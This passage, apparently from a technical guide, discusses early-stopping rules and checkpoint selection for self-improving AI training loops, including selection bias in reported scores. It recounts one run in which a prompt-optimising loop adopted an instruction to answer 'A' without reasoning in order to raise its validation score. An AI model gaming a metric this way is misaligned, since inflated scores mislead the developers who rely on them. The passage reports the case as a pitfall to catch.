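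On SearchQA, a question-answering task, the rule stopped after 4 of 40 planned rounds and saved 91.6% of the tokens. The version it returned scored 82.43% on new questions, compared with 82.00% for the version chosen after all 40 rounds. However, Yin and colleagues tested loops that rewrite prompts and written instructions without changing the model's weights. Those loops discard a new version that does no better, whereas R-Zero continues from the new weights even if they do no better. A developer who adapted the rule for R-Zero would have to compare each new solver with the best checkpoint, and the savings might differ.

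#### Choosing the checkpoint to keep

The checkpoint with the highest validation score isn't always the best one. In another of Yin and colleagues' runs, on the LiveMath set of mathematics questions, the loop eventually adopted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning. The validation score jumped because "A" was the right answer unusually often. Their rule would have stopped that run in round eight for lack of progress and returned the version from round one. The rule can't detect this kind of trick, so a developer should also read some of the solver's answers before accepting a sudden gain.

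Even without such tricks, the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above their true level on average. DiagEvo partly avoids this problem by choosing the checkpoint on 600 labeled validation questions and reporting results on separate benchmarks. Li and colleagues instead report the best benchmark average over the rounds, which inflates the score of every method they compare. A developer should choose the checkpoint on the validation questions, then score it once on questions not used in the choice.
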